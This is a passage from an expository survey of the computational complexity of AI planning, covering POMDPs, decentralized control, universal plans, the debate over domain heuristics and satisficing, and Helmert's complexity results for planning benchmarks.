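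In their example, the goal is to build a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. Digging and then building produces a castle with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8, while trying to build twice gives 1 − (¾)² = 7/16. This is easy to work out by hand because there are only four states. In a large problem with a compact description, though, each action may multiply the number of possible outcomes, and the chance of success is a sum over all of them.

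Littman and colleagues proved that even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is complete for PP, the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of a computation's random outcomes are successes. Deciding whether a good enough sequence exists is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and then solving a PP problem to check it. Without chance, a planner could at least check a guessed sequence quickly.

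### Partial observation and beliefs

Kaelbling and colleagues introduce hidden information with the example of a robot that has a map of an office building but unreliable wheels and sensors. It sometimes overshoots a turn, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot might be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner but not know whether it is on the fourth or the seventh floor. The best action for the more likely floor may be a bad choice, and a detour to read a sign could be worthwhile.

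A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations to an MDP, with a function *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) that gives the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. The agent sees the observation but not the state. It can summarize everything it has seen and done in a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to each state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

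*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum over all the states *s* where the agent might have been gives the probability that it arrived in *s′*. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

A robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal in square 3. It can recognize the goal, but the other three squares look the same. Moving east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that runs into a wall stays where it is. At first it considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs for those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and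 0.74. The robot has learned that it is probably at the east end, although it has observed only that it is not at the goal.

Every action in a POMDP changes both the world and the agent's belief, and the best policy accounts for both effects. The agent therefore doesn't need separate rules for gathering information.

### The tiger problem

The standard small example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It loses 1 point for listening, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a randomly chosen door and the game starts again.

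At first, each door has a 0.5 probability of hiding the tiger. After one growl from the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Opening the right door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so it is too early to open a door. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right door would then earn about 6.7 on average. If the second growl comes from the right instead, it cancels out the first, and the belief returns to 0.5.

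An agent without memory cannot play this game well. If it reacts only to the latest growl, it must either open a door at 85% confidence, and lose on average, or keep listening forever and take a penalty each time. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) notes that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy in a POMDP, and that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

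The number of situations an agent can distinguish grows quickly if it remembers its past actions and observations. Three actions and two observations give six possibilities at each step, so ten steps give 6^10, or about 60 million, possible histories. A policy for ten steps must specify an action for each of the 1,023 sequences of up to nine observations, and the number of such policies has 489 digits.

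The tiger problem nevertheless has a simple solution. With a discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen until one side is two growls ahead and then open the other door. The agent only has to remember the difference between the two counts, a number from −2 to 2, instead of its whole history. The main question behind the hardness results is whether every POMDP has such a simple summary.

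### Finite horizons

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any policy for a POMDP has an expected total reward of at least *K* over a finite horizon (a fixed number of steps) is PSPACE-complete. This holds even when the description lists every state and the horizon has fewer steps than there are states. Hidden information is therefore enough to make planning hard, even without compact descriptions.

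A version of the earlier 3-SAT example, with 40 variables and 160 clauses, shows how. A random draw selects one clause, and the agent can't see which. The agent then sets the variables one at a time and receives a reward of 1 if its choices satisfy that clause. The state only has to record which clause was drawn, how many variables the agent has set, and whether the clause is satisfied yet, which makes about 13,000 states. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to satisfy that one. Since it can't, it can guarantee the reward only by satisfying all 160 at once, which means solving the whole 3-SAT problem.

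The agent in this game observes nothing, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning without observations is NP-complete. To prove PSPACE-hardness, they let chance set some of the variables. The agent sees these settings and must adapt its later choices to them. The problem is then to decide whether there is a choice for the first variable such that, for every setting of the second, there is a choice for the third, and so on, that satisfies every clause. This is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

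Polynomial memory is also enough to solve a finite-horizon POMDP. A computer can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and the best totals so far. For ten steps of the tiger problem, it would visit up to 60 million histories but store only one at a time.

### Policies without a short description

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis gave strong evidence that an agent cannot always follow an optimal policy for a POMDP using only polynomial time and memory while it acts, even if the designer had unlimited computation to prepare the policy in advance. This limit applies to stored rules as well as to planners.

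The argument uses the game with a secret clause. Suppose that every such game with a winning policy had one that fits in a short, fast program. One could then decide whether the agent can win by guessing the program and checking that its choices satisfy every clause, however chance sets its own variables. Questions that ask whether some short object passes a quick test against every possible challenge make up the class Σ₂P. The game is PSPACE-complete, so all of PSPACE would lie within Σ₂P. Hardly any complexity theorist believes that, although nobody has disproved it.

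The result concerns the worst case, and some POMDPs do have very short optimal policies, such as the running score in the tiger problem. But there is probably no general method for compressing a policy, because some problems have no shorter optimal policy.

### Nearly optimal policies

An agent that settles for less than the best possible reward might do well in the secret-clause game without solving a hard problem. An assignment that fails one clause out of 160 still earns the reward more than 99% of the time, and if each clause has three different variables, setting every variable by coin toss earns it seven times in eight on average. The original PSPACE-hardness proof does not rule this out. Golowich and colleagues observe that, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the proof covers only approximations with an exponentially small error.

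Later proofs closed most of this gap. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT instances that some assignment satisfies completely from those where no assignment satisfies much more than seven-eighths of the clauses. Reliably beating the coin toss is therefore hard even in the game without observations. For POMDPs in general, Golowich and colleagues credit several papers, the latest by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk in 2001, with proving that even approximating the best achievable value to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard.

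Golowich and colleagues extended the result on policy length in the same way. Under a standard assumption about exponential-time classes, some POMDPs have no approximately optimal policy that can be described in even quasi-polynomial length, which grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*). They also found planning becomes much easier when every observation is reliably informative about the state, a condition the secret-clause game violates completely.

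### Infinite horizons

If a POMDP has no final step, some questions about it are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for the question of whether a POMDP with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon has a policy whose value is at least a given number.

This result is narrower than it may sound. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards no larger than 1, everything after the first 200 steps changes the total by less than 0.001. A computer can ignore those steps, solve the finite problem that remains, and get within 0.001 of the true value. Given enough time, it can get arbitrarily close by extending the horizon. If the best value is above or below the given number, this procedure will eventually show it. It runs forever only when the two are exactly equal, and no algorithm can detect every such tie, though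 an agent has little reason to care about one.

The result matters more when there is no discounting. Madani, Hanks and Condon also proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan, of any length, reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. Without discounting, a computer cannot ignore the distant future, because the plan that succeeds may be longer than any it has tried. Even approximating the best probability is undecidable. The theorem does not apply to an agent that can take only a fixed number of steps, but that agent still faces the PSPACE-complete problem.

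### Teams

Planning gets harder again when several agents share a reward but each makes its own observations, as in robot soccer or the control of a power grid. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, even when the states are listed individually and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. It includes all of EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this kind of planning. If NEXP is larger than EXP, as theorists believe, the problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

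Their proof uses a puzzle in which the aim is to cover a square board with tiles of several types, following rules about which types may be next to each other. The puzzle gives the board's width as a binary number, so 41 digits are enough to describe a board over a trillion squares wide. In the planning version, two agents each learn the position of one randomly chosen square, bit by bit, and must name a tile for it. They lose if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighboring squares. Neither knows which square the other has, so to be sure of never losing, they must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire board. They can do this only if such a tiling exists.

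The problem remains hard even when the two agents' observations together reveal the exact state. If the agents could pool their observations at every step, they would face an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve when its states are listed explicitly. The hardness here therefore comes entirely from what each agent doesn't know about the other's observations.

### Seeing ahead

Pla and colleagues found that more information does not always make planning easier. They studied an agent in an MDP that gets a preview before each move, showing where every possible sequence of ℓ actions would actually take it. A driver with live traffic reports has a similar preview. The preview can only improve the results the agent could achieve, since the agent is free to ignore it.

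A new linear program can still find the best policy in polynomial time when the agent has a one-step preview, but planning is NP-hard with a preview of two or more steps. The number of possible previews is large in both cases. With ten states and five actions, a one-step preview can take 10^5 forms and a two-step preview up to 10^30. But a one-step preview covers only the agent's next move, so each possible next state has a single value, and the agent picks the action with the best total. A two-step preview also gives the agent some information about the move after that. The value of its new state then depends on what it has already seen, so the planner can no longer summarize each state with one number.

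Engineers often control machines with a related method, model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a short forecast, carries out the first action and then plans again. Pla and colleagues conclude that any such controller that runs efficiently must sometimes choose a suboptimal action, even when its forecasts are exact. As with their NP-hardness theorem, this assumes that P and NP are different.

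## The argument that limited agents must rely on domain heuristics

In the 1980s several AI researchers gave up on general planners, partly because of hardness results. Their case, as it applies to any agent with limited computing power, has five steps:

1. A general planner must find a plan for any goal in any world that someone can describe.
2. That problem is intractable.
3. Every real agent has bounded computing power.
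4. So no real agent can run a general planner.
5. So the competence of real agents comes from domain heuristics.

None of these researchers put the argument in exactly this form, and some had reasons for abandoning planning that don't depend on complexity theory.

### From planning to improvisation

David Chapman came to the argument as a graduate student at MIT, when he built a planner as part of a learning program. He copied NOAH, which he had heard was the best planner available. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) recalled that after three misconceived versions he had a working planner but did not know why it worked. He then wrote a cleaner one, TWEAK, and proved that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

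TWEAK leaves the order of a plan's steps open as long as it can, to avoid undoing arbitrary early choices. It must therefore keep checking whether a fact is sure to hold at a given point in the plan, whatever order the steps end up in. This check takes polynomial time only because TWEAK's actions are as simple as STRIPS operators.

Suppose a large block has room on top for two others, and a half-finished plan puts blocks A, B and C on it in no fixed order. To determine whether A will fit, TWEAK's test checks whether any single step could fill the space. Placing B or C alone leaves one space, so the test finds no problem. But if B and C both go first, A won't fit. To detect this, a planner has to consider combinations of steps, whose number grows exponentially. Chapman proved that the check becomes NP-hard when the effects of an action can depend on the situation, as they do in nearly every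 real domain.

He saw three ways out. One was to hope that the cases arising in practice would be easy. He doubted they would be, but called this an empirical question. Another was to accept plans that sometimes fail. He preferred the third, which was to give up some generality. He proposed a planner built around a few dozen patterns that recur across many domains, such as a limited resource that some actions use up and others replenish, each with its own fast methods. Such a planner is a compromise between a general planner and a set of domain heuristics. His conclusion went further. Since planning problems can encode any computation, he thought it made no more sense to study "the planning problem" than "the computation problem". He suspected that people improvise, doing something easy and fixing it when it fails.

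Chapman and Philip Agre then built Pengi, a program that improvises as it plays the video game Pengo (Agre and Chapman 1987). In Pengo, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. Pengi has no explicit model of the game. A fixed logic circuit chooses the next action based on the visual system's current output. The circuit identifies bees by their role, such as "the bee I am chasing", rather than by individual names, so the same wiring works for any bee.

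In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) gave four objections to treating a plan as a program for the agent to execute: constructing such plans is intractable, the world changes unpredictably, the plans need too much detail, and the agent still has to work out which real object each symbol in the plan refers to. Only the first objection depends on the hardness theorems.

In one Pengo position, no ice block is in line with the bee. A planner might decide to go to the left of a block, kick it so that it stops against another one, go around to the top, and kick it at the bee. Because the bee is moving, the program carrying out this plan must keep checking that it still makes sense. Pengi instead decides afresh at every moment what to do. But Agre and Chapman stressed that improvisation also involves ideas about what might happen next, and complained that other researchers had missed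 this. They therefore disagree with advocates of planning partly about how far ahead to look and how long to stay committed to the result.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued mainly from engineering experience. A planner may tell a robot to move from A to B, but another planner then has to find a path, and something else has to run the motors. In *Planning is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What To Do* (1987), Brooks observed that every such chain ends in a program that simply does the right thing. He saw no reason why robots couldn't do without the planners above that program.

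Brooks's examples use feedback from the physical world in place of calculation. A robot can put a peg in a tight hole without knowing the hole's exact position by tilting the peg and pressing with a suitable force, so that the peg slides along the surface until its corner drops in. Marc Raibert's hopping robots controlled their hopping height, forward speed and body angle without planning where the foot would land. Brooks thought that intelligent behavior needs very little computing power and that researchers had been organizing it wrongly. He proposed building both kinds of robot to see which worked better. In the peg example, though, the robot needs little computation partly because its designer has already solved the problem by choosing a force and angle that ensure the peg goes in.

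The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd proposed a similar account of human reasoning, summarized by Sweers (2015), in which people have an "adaptive toolbox" of fast heuristics that evolution or learning has fitted to the environment. One such heuristic, "take the best", compares two options on the most reliable cue and looks at the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person might first ask whether either is a national capital. Take the best can give accurate answers from very little information. According to *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), such heuristics succeed because they exploit features of the environment.

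Herbert Simon's work had inspired much of the research on heuristics, but he did not join the move away from planning. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) disputed the claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to support step 5. It covers search procedures that try candidates one at a time, never repeat a candidate, and see how well each one scores. If every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, all such procedures do equally well on average.

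An example with three candidate plans, each of which either works or fails, shows why. There are eight possible combinations of outcomes. Whichever plan a procedure tries first works in four of them, and whichever it tries second works in two of the remaining four. After two attempts, every procedure has therefore found a working plan in six of the eight cases. Choosing the next plan differently cannot improve on this, because the result for one plan carries no information about the others.

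By the no-free-lunch theorem, a procedure that beats blind guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others. Advocates of domain heuristics can take this as a reason to fit each procedure to its environment.

But the theorem assumes a world with no regularities. If a thousand plans can each work or fail, there are 2^1000 combinations of outcomes, and fewer than 2^101 of them can be described in at most 100 binary digits. Planning problems with compact descriptions come from a similarly tiny minority. A planner can also use the problem's description to predict what a plan would do, whereas the procedures in the theorem learn only from the scores of the candidates they try. The theorem concerns the number of attempts, not computing time, so it doesn't establish whether planning is intractable. And if all combinations were equally likely, domain heuristics would fail too, because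 there would be no regularities for them to exploit.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Step 1 sets a standard that many defenders of planning reject. Wentworth, for example, required general-purpose search to handle only a broad range of problems.

Step 2 is correct only for a planner that is always right and always fast. None of the hardness theorems rules out a planner that quickly solves most of the problems it meets and gives up on the rest. Bylander wrote that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, because no creature has time for intractable computations. But he accepted theories in which a creature efficiently solves most instances of a problem and fails on some.

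In 1996 Bylander published a probabilistic analysis of STRIPS problems whose operators have randomly chosen preconditions and effects. If there are few operators, there is probably a goal that none of them achieves, and a quick check proves that no plan exists. If there are many, a simple algorithm usually finds a plan because there are so many ways to make progress. The hard problems are mostly in a fairly narrow range between these extremes. In 2004 Jussi Rintanen tested planners on random problems from that range, and one that translated the problems into logical formulas did better than two that used heuristic local search.

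These results show that a PSPACE-complete problem can be easy on average, but averages over random operators are weak evidence about any particular environment, because real delivery firms, kitchens and factories aren't random. Some may also push their problems toward the hard range. A dispatcher who keeps accepting orders until the trucks are nearly full will often have to decide whether one more can fit, which is much harder than scheduling a half-empty fleet.

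Better evidence comes from planners working on structured problems. Weld's *Recent Advances in AI Planning* (1999) reported that a general planner had found a 105-action logistics plan in six minutes, in a world with 10^16 states. Checking every state at a million per second would take more than 300 years. At least some practical cases had turned out to be easy, although Chapman had guessed fourteen years earlier that they would not.

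Nobody disputes step 3, but step 4 doesn't follow from it and bounded computing power alone. The hardness theorems describe how running time grows with problem size, and a real agent only meets problems up to a certain size. So the theorems matter in practice only if the agent's problems are large and the exponential part of the running time depends on their full size. Sometimes it depends only on one feature of the problem. If a method takes 2^*k* × *n* steps, where *n* is the problem's size and *k* measures that feature, a problem with *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10 takes only about a million steps.

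### Heuristics are algorithms too

The move from step 4 to step 5 has a more basic flaw. The theorems apply to every algorithm, including heuristics, so if a problem has no fast and correct solution method, no set of domain heuristics can solve it both quickly and correctly.

In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) criticize a common habit in cognitive science. A researcher proposes that people solve some problem, learns that the problem is NP-hard, and then says that people solve it with heuristics. Suppose the theory is that drivers find the shortest route through all their stops, and that they do this by always going to the nearest one next. On some maps, this rule gives a longer route, so the theory makes two incompatible predictions about what drivers will do. If drivers do follow the nearest-stop rule, the researcher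 should drop the claim that they find the shortest route.

Unless P = NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues used this earlier observation by Uwe Schöning to answer the possible defense that a heuristic is wrong in only a handful of cases. If a fast heuristic failed on only finitely many inputs, one could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. The combined method would be fast and always right, which is possible for an NP-hard problem only if P = NP. However, the failures could still be so rare that an agent hardly ever meets one.

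Combining heuristics doesn't help either. Suppose an agent has twenty fast heuristics, and for every problem with a reasonably short plan, at least one of them finds such a plan. The agent could run all twenty, check each result by simulating it in its world model, and keep one that works. It would then have a fast general planner for short plans, so if P ≠ NP, no such set of heuristics exists. Van Rooij and colleagues also covered problems whose answers are hard to check. For these, there might be a set of heuristics whose results always include a right answer, but the agent would have no fast way to identify it.

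Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that a theory of a mental ability must describe something a mind could compute with realistic resources, a claim known as the tractable cognition thesis. "Realistic" usually means polynomial time, though van Rooij has also argued for a looser version that allows exponential time in a quantity that stays small, like *k* above. The thesis rules out a mind that always finds the best plan, whether by search or by heuristics, so it doesn't favor either method.

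Some theorists try to avoid the thesis by saying that people only act *as if* they had done an intractable calculation. Wright and van Rooij examined five readings of this phrase in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* and found that none avoids the problem. If people behaved in every case as if they had solved an NP-hard problem, something in them would have to produce the right answers quickly, which no fast procedure can do.

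Accepting less than the best answer doesn't always make a problem tractable. Gigerenzer has suggested that decision-making is intractable because optimal decisions are demanded, and that finding "good enough" ones is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues replied that some good-enough problems are as hard as the originals. For example, satisfying a required number of clauses in a logical formula is generally NP-hard, even if that number is below the maximum. Limiting the inputs can work better. If every clause contains at most two variables, a fast algorithm can decide whether all the clauses can be true together. Van Rooij and colleagues approved of Gigerenzer's attempt to describe a more modest ability, but held that he still had to prove it tractable.

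### Rules for every situation

A similar dispute broke out in 1989 over "universal plans", which Marcel Schoppers had proposed for robots in unpredictable surroundings. A universal plan gives an action for every possible state, so the robot can read its sensors and react immediately. Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table of reactions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. With 40 yes-or-no sensors, the table would have more than a trillion rows. He concluded that an agent has to do some thinking between sensing and acting. Ginsberg counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that gives the right action in most situations.

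In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that Ginsberg's calculation applies to arbitrary tables. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit exponentially large in the number of pixels. Vision works because images have structure. Chapman expected the relation between what an agent sees and what it should do to have structure too, which a small circuit could exploit. A little memory also helps, and Pengi's visual system has some.

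Chapman made his case with Blockhead, a program he had written in a day. Ginsberg had suggested that universal plans could not cope with stacking labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Blockhead solves a more general version of this problem, copying any stack it is shown. With 45 blocks there are about 10^56 possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a circuit of 152 logic gates.

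Blockhead does this with a few visual markers that it can move around the scene. It keeps one marker on the block it is copying, puts a second on another block with the same letter, and runs a third up to the top of whatever is piled on that matching block. It then moves the pile to the table one block at a time, adds the matching block to the new stack, and moves the first marker up to the next letter. It never has to identify the blocks in the pile, so it takes the same action in an enormous number of arrangements.

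Chapman admitted that the problem was trivial, so Blockhead shows only that a small circuit can exploit the structure of an easy problem. Blockhead may also use more moves than necessary. In 1994 Bart Selman proved, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that some goals in the blocks world have no small, fast universal plan that always produces the shortest sequence of moves.

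Two years later, Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that some planning problems have no small, fast universal plan that reliably reaches the goal, even if the plan may take any route. Their proof builds one world for all 3-SAT problems with a given number of variables. For 40 variables, the world contains a fact for each of 512,000 possible clauses, and the goal is to mark every clause as satisfied. To pose a particular 3-SAT problem, one marks every clause outside it as satisfied before starting. A single universal plan for this world would therefore solve every 40-variable 3-SAT problem. One would follow the plan for at most 512,080 steps and check whether it reached the goal.

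If small and fast universal plans existed for every number of variables, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which most theorists believe does not happen. The proof assumes nothing about how the universal plan is produced, so unlimited preparation time would not help the designer. The result holds even when operators delete nothing and have at most two preconditions each, so long plans are not the cause of the difficulty.

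Universal plans become possible again if they may be huge, like Ginsberg's table, or slow. A slow one can be an ordinary planner that works out a whole plan in each state, returns the first action and discards the rest. This planner has to find shortest plans, because otherwise each new plan may undo the previous step and leave the agent going back and forth forever.

Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their theorem too negatively. They thought that universal plans probably had great advantages in fast-changing environments, and noted that a small, fast one exists whenever shortest plans can be found in polynomial time. This supports Chapman's reply, since the existence of such a plan depends on the structure of the environment. But planners can exploit structure too, and Chapman pointed out that Ginsberg had defended planning by arguing that our environment behaves predictably.

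### Limited classes of problems

An agent with bounded computing power can do well only on a limited class of problems. This part of the argument holds for both planners and domain heuristics. The remaining dispute is over which works better on such a class. In the delivery problem, the dispatcher's rule is faster, but a planner handles road changes better.

The toolbox theory also has to explain how people came to have the right heuristics for their environment. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues examined the theory and two other proposals for making cognition tractable, and argued that all three only move the intractable problem from the individual mind to evolution.

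Chapman didn't think that improvisation could replace planning everywhere. He wrote in 1989 that many tasks require people to make and use plans, though he had no clear idea how to study them. He also listed the fairest criticisms of Pengi: it works in only one domain, it doesn't improve with practice, and it fails to recognize some kinds of new situation. He hoped that learning new skills from practice would fix all three. He dismissed the popular idea of adding a planner to a reactive system, because planning as then understood took too much computation and reactive systems didn't look far enough ahead. He also said that no planner could survive in Pengo itself.

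## Good-enough plans and the decision to stop searching

A dispatcher whose truck is waiting at the gate can use any delivery plan that gets the packages out today, even if it isn't the shortest. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. He developed the idea in two papers, from 1955 and 1956, when economic theory assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome, and can calculate which option ranks highest.

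### Aspiration levels

Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such calculations in complex situations. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he proposed that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with their aspiration level as the dividing line. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may come one at a time, in which case the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a higher offer will follow.

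A fixed standard also narrows the search, because the agent can first pick out satisfactory outcomes and then examine only the actions that might lead to them. Simon thought that chess players do this when they look for a move that forces a clearly won position, whatever the opponent replies. He tried the method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample. Simon also noted that the method saves work only if a player can recognize enough of the won positions as won.

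An agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an agent that keeps failing will eventually accept something. It can instead keep its standard and consider a wider range of options, which Simon associated with persistence. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose among the options he had listed and tried to invent safer ones.

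### Simple rules in a suitable environment

In his 1956 paper, Simon asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be if its environment is favorable. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he says the paper uses the metaphor of a maze to model formally how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive.

In the simplest case the organism needs only food. It wanders through the maze at random until it sees some, then goes straight to it. Suppose *d* paths lead on from each junction and the organism can see *v* moves ahead, so each move brings *d*^*v* new junctions into view. If a fraction *p* of junctions have food, the chance that a given move reveals no food is (1 − *p*) to the power *d*^*v*. An organism that can go *H* moves without eating has *H* − *v* moves in which to spot food and still reach it.

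If food is at one junction in 10,000, ten paths leave each junction, and the organism can see three moves ahead, each move reveals 1,000 new junctions. An organism that can go 100 moves between meals sees 97,000 junctions while it still has time to reach food, so its chance of starving is about 1 in 16,000. It needs no map and no plan longer than three moves. But if food is ten times scarcer, the same behavior leads to starvation 38% of the time.

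An organism with several needs can keep a store for each and refill whichever is running low, so it doesn't have to weigh food against water on a common scale. Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox builds on this part of Simon's work.

### The General Problem Solver

During the same period, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that ran in 1957 and was meant to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. Its central technique was means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an action that would remove it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the procedure.

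Suppose the truck in the delivery problem is at location 1, and package 5 is at location 3 but belongs at location 7. Means-ends analysis then goes as follows:

1. The package is in the wrong place. Unloading it at 7 would fix that, but this requires the package to be in the truck and the truck to be at 7.
2. Loading the package at 3 would put it in the truck, but this requires the truck to be at 3.
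3. Driving from 1 to 3 is possible right away, so the program adds that to the plan, followed by the loading.
4. The truck still has to be at 7, so the program adds the drive from 3 to 7 and then the unloading.

The resulting plan has four actions, and the program has looked at only a few of the 290 operators. If it had sent the truck to 7 before fetching the package, it would have wasted a trip. GPS reduced this risk by ranking differences and working on the more difficult ones first. Getting a package into the truck counts as more difficult than moving the truck, because it depends on where the truck is.

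For ordinary deliveries, the program behaves like a driver following the dispatcher's rule. They behave differently when no road leads out of location 7. If the program delivers there first, it finds no action that will get the truck to the next package. It can then return to its earlier choice and start with a different package, whereas the driver is stuck. But returning to earlier choices is search, and in bad cases the number of choices to revisit grows exponentially.

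GPS still needed people to supply a table of which actions reduce which differences. A STRIPS description makes the table unnecessary, because each operator lists the facts it adds. Later planners also calculate heuristic functions from these descriptions.

In 1976 Newell and Simon drew on this experience to propose what they called the heuristic search hypothesis. It holds that people and computers solve problems by building candidate solutions step by step, using information from the problem to decide what to try next. They argued that search has to be selective because computing power is limited. Critics of general planners cite the same limit as a reason to reject search.

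Newell and Simon called techniques like means-ends analysis "weak methods", which an agent uses when it knows too little about a subject to go straight to the answer. These methods mostly postpone the exponential growth of a search rather than prevent it. Chess masters do better because they recognize about 50,000 patterns, each of which suggests what to do, and they seldom examine more than a hundred lines of play. On this account, an expert applies a general procedure to a large stock of domain heuristics. Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about large searches, since computers later beat the best human players with searches millions of times larger than a master's.

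### What a lower standard buys

In the worst case, accepting any plan at all does not make planning easier, since Bylander's theorem puts no limit on a plan's length.

Finding a plan that meets a fixed standard can be as hard as finding the best one. Suppose a planner could quickly find a delivery plan of at most *K* actions whenever one exists. If the shortest plan has at most 40 actions, the planner could start with *K* = 20, then try 10 or 30 depending on the result, and find the shortest plan in at most six attempts. Satisficing therefore saves work only if the standard is loose enough, or if the agent lowers it when the search becomes too hard.

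In many practical domains, planning is far easier when a good-enough plan will do. In *Complexity results for standard benchmark domains in planning*, Helmert (2003) found it surprising how little was known about the problems researchers used to compare planners. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) had already established the complexity of eight domains from the 1998 and 2000 planning competitions, and *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) extended the analysis to the next two competitions. The table gives a selection of these results.

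| Domain | Any plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper: a robot carries balls between rooms | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Logistics: trucks and airplanes deliver packages | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Grid: a robot moves keys past locked doors | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Elevator, ordinary passengers | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Elevator, with restricted floors and escorts | NP-complete | NP-complete |
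| Mystery: deliveries with limited fuel | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| FreeCell: a solitaire card game | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Airport: aircraft on taxiways | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The delivery problem belongs with Logistics. Helmert proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-complete even with a single truck, unlimited room and a direct road between every two locations. The difficulty comes from loops. If one package must go from location 3 to location 7 and another from 7 to 3, a truck that starts elsewhere has to visit one of the two locations twice. Longer loops have the same effect. To minimize driving, the planner must find the smallest set of locations that includes at least one from every loop, and send the truck to those twice. With ten locations it can try all 1,024 sets, but with a hundred there are about 10^30.

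The dispatcher avoids this problem by not minimizing anything. The rule uses at most four actions per package, and any plan needs at least two, a load and an unload. So the dispatcher's plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, however many packages there are.

The blocks world is similar. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, traced the difficulty of finding shortest plans to what they called deadlocks. Suppose block A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to go on the table first. A simple method finds the shortest plan when there are no deadlocks, but when many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to choose the fewest blocks to put aside. Moving every misplaced block to the table first takes at most twice as many moves as necessary, since each of those blocks has to move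 at least once in any plan.

Accepting longer plans doesn't help when fuel is limited. In the Mystery domain, a truck uses a unit of fuel from a location's supply each time it leaves. If every location has one unit and is waiting for a package, the truck must visit all of them without leaving the same one twice. Finding such a route is a well-known NP-complete problem, so it is hard to find any plan that works.

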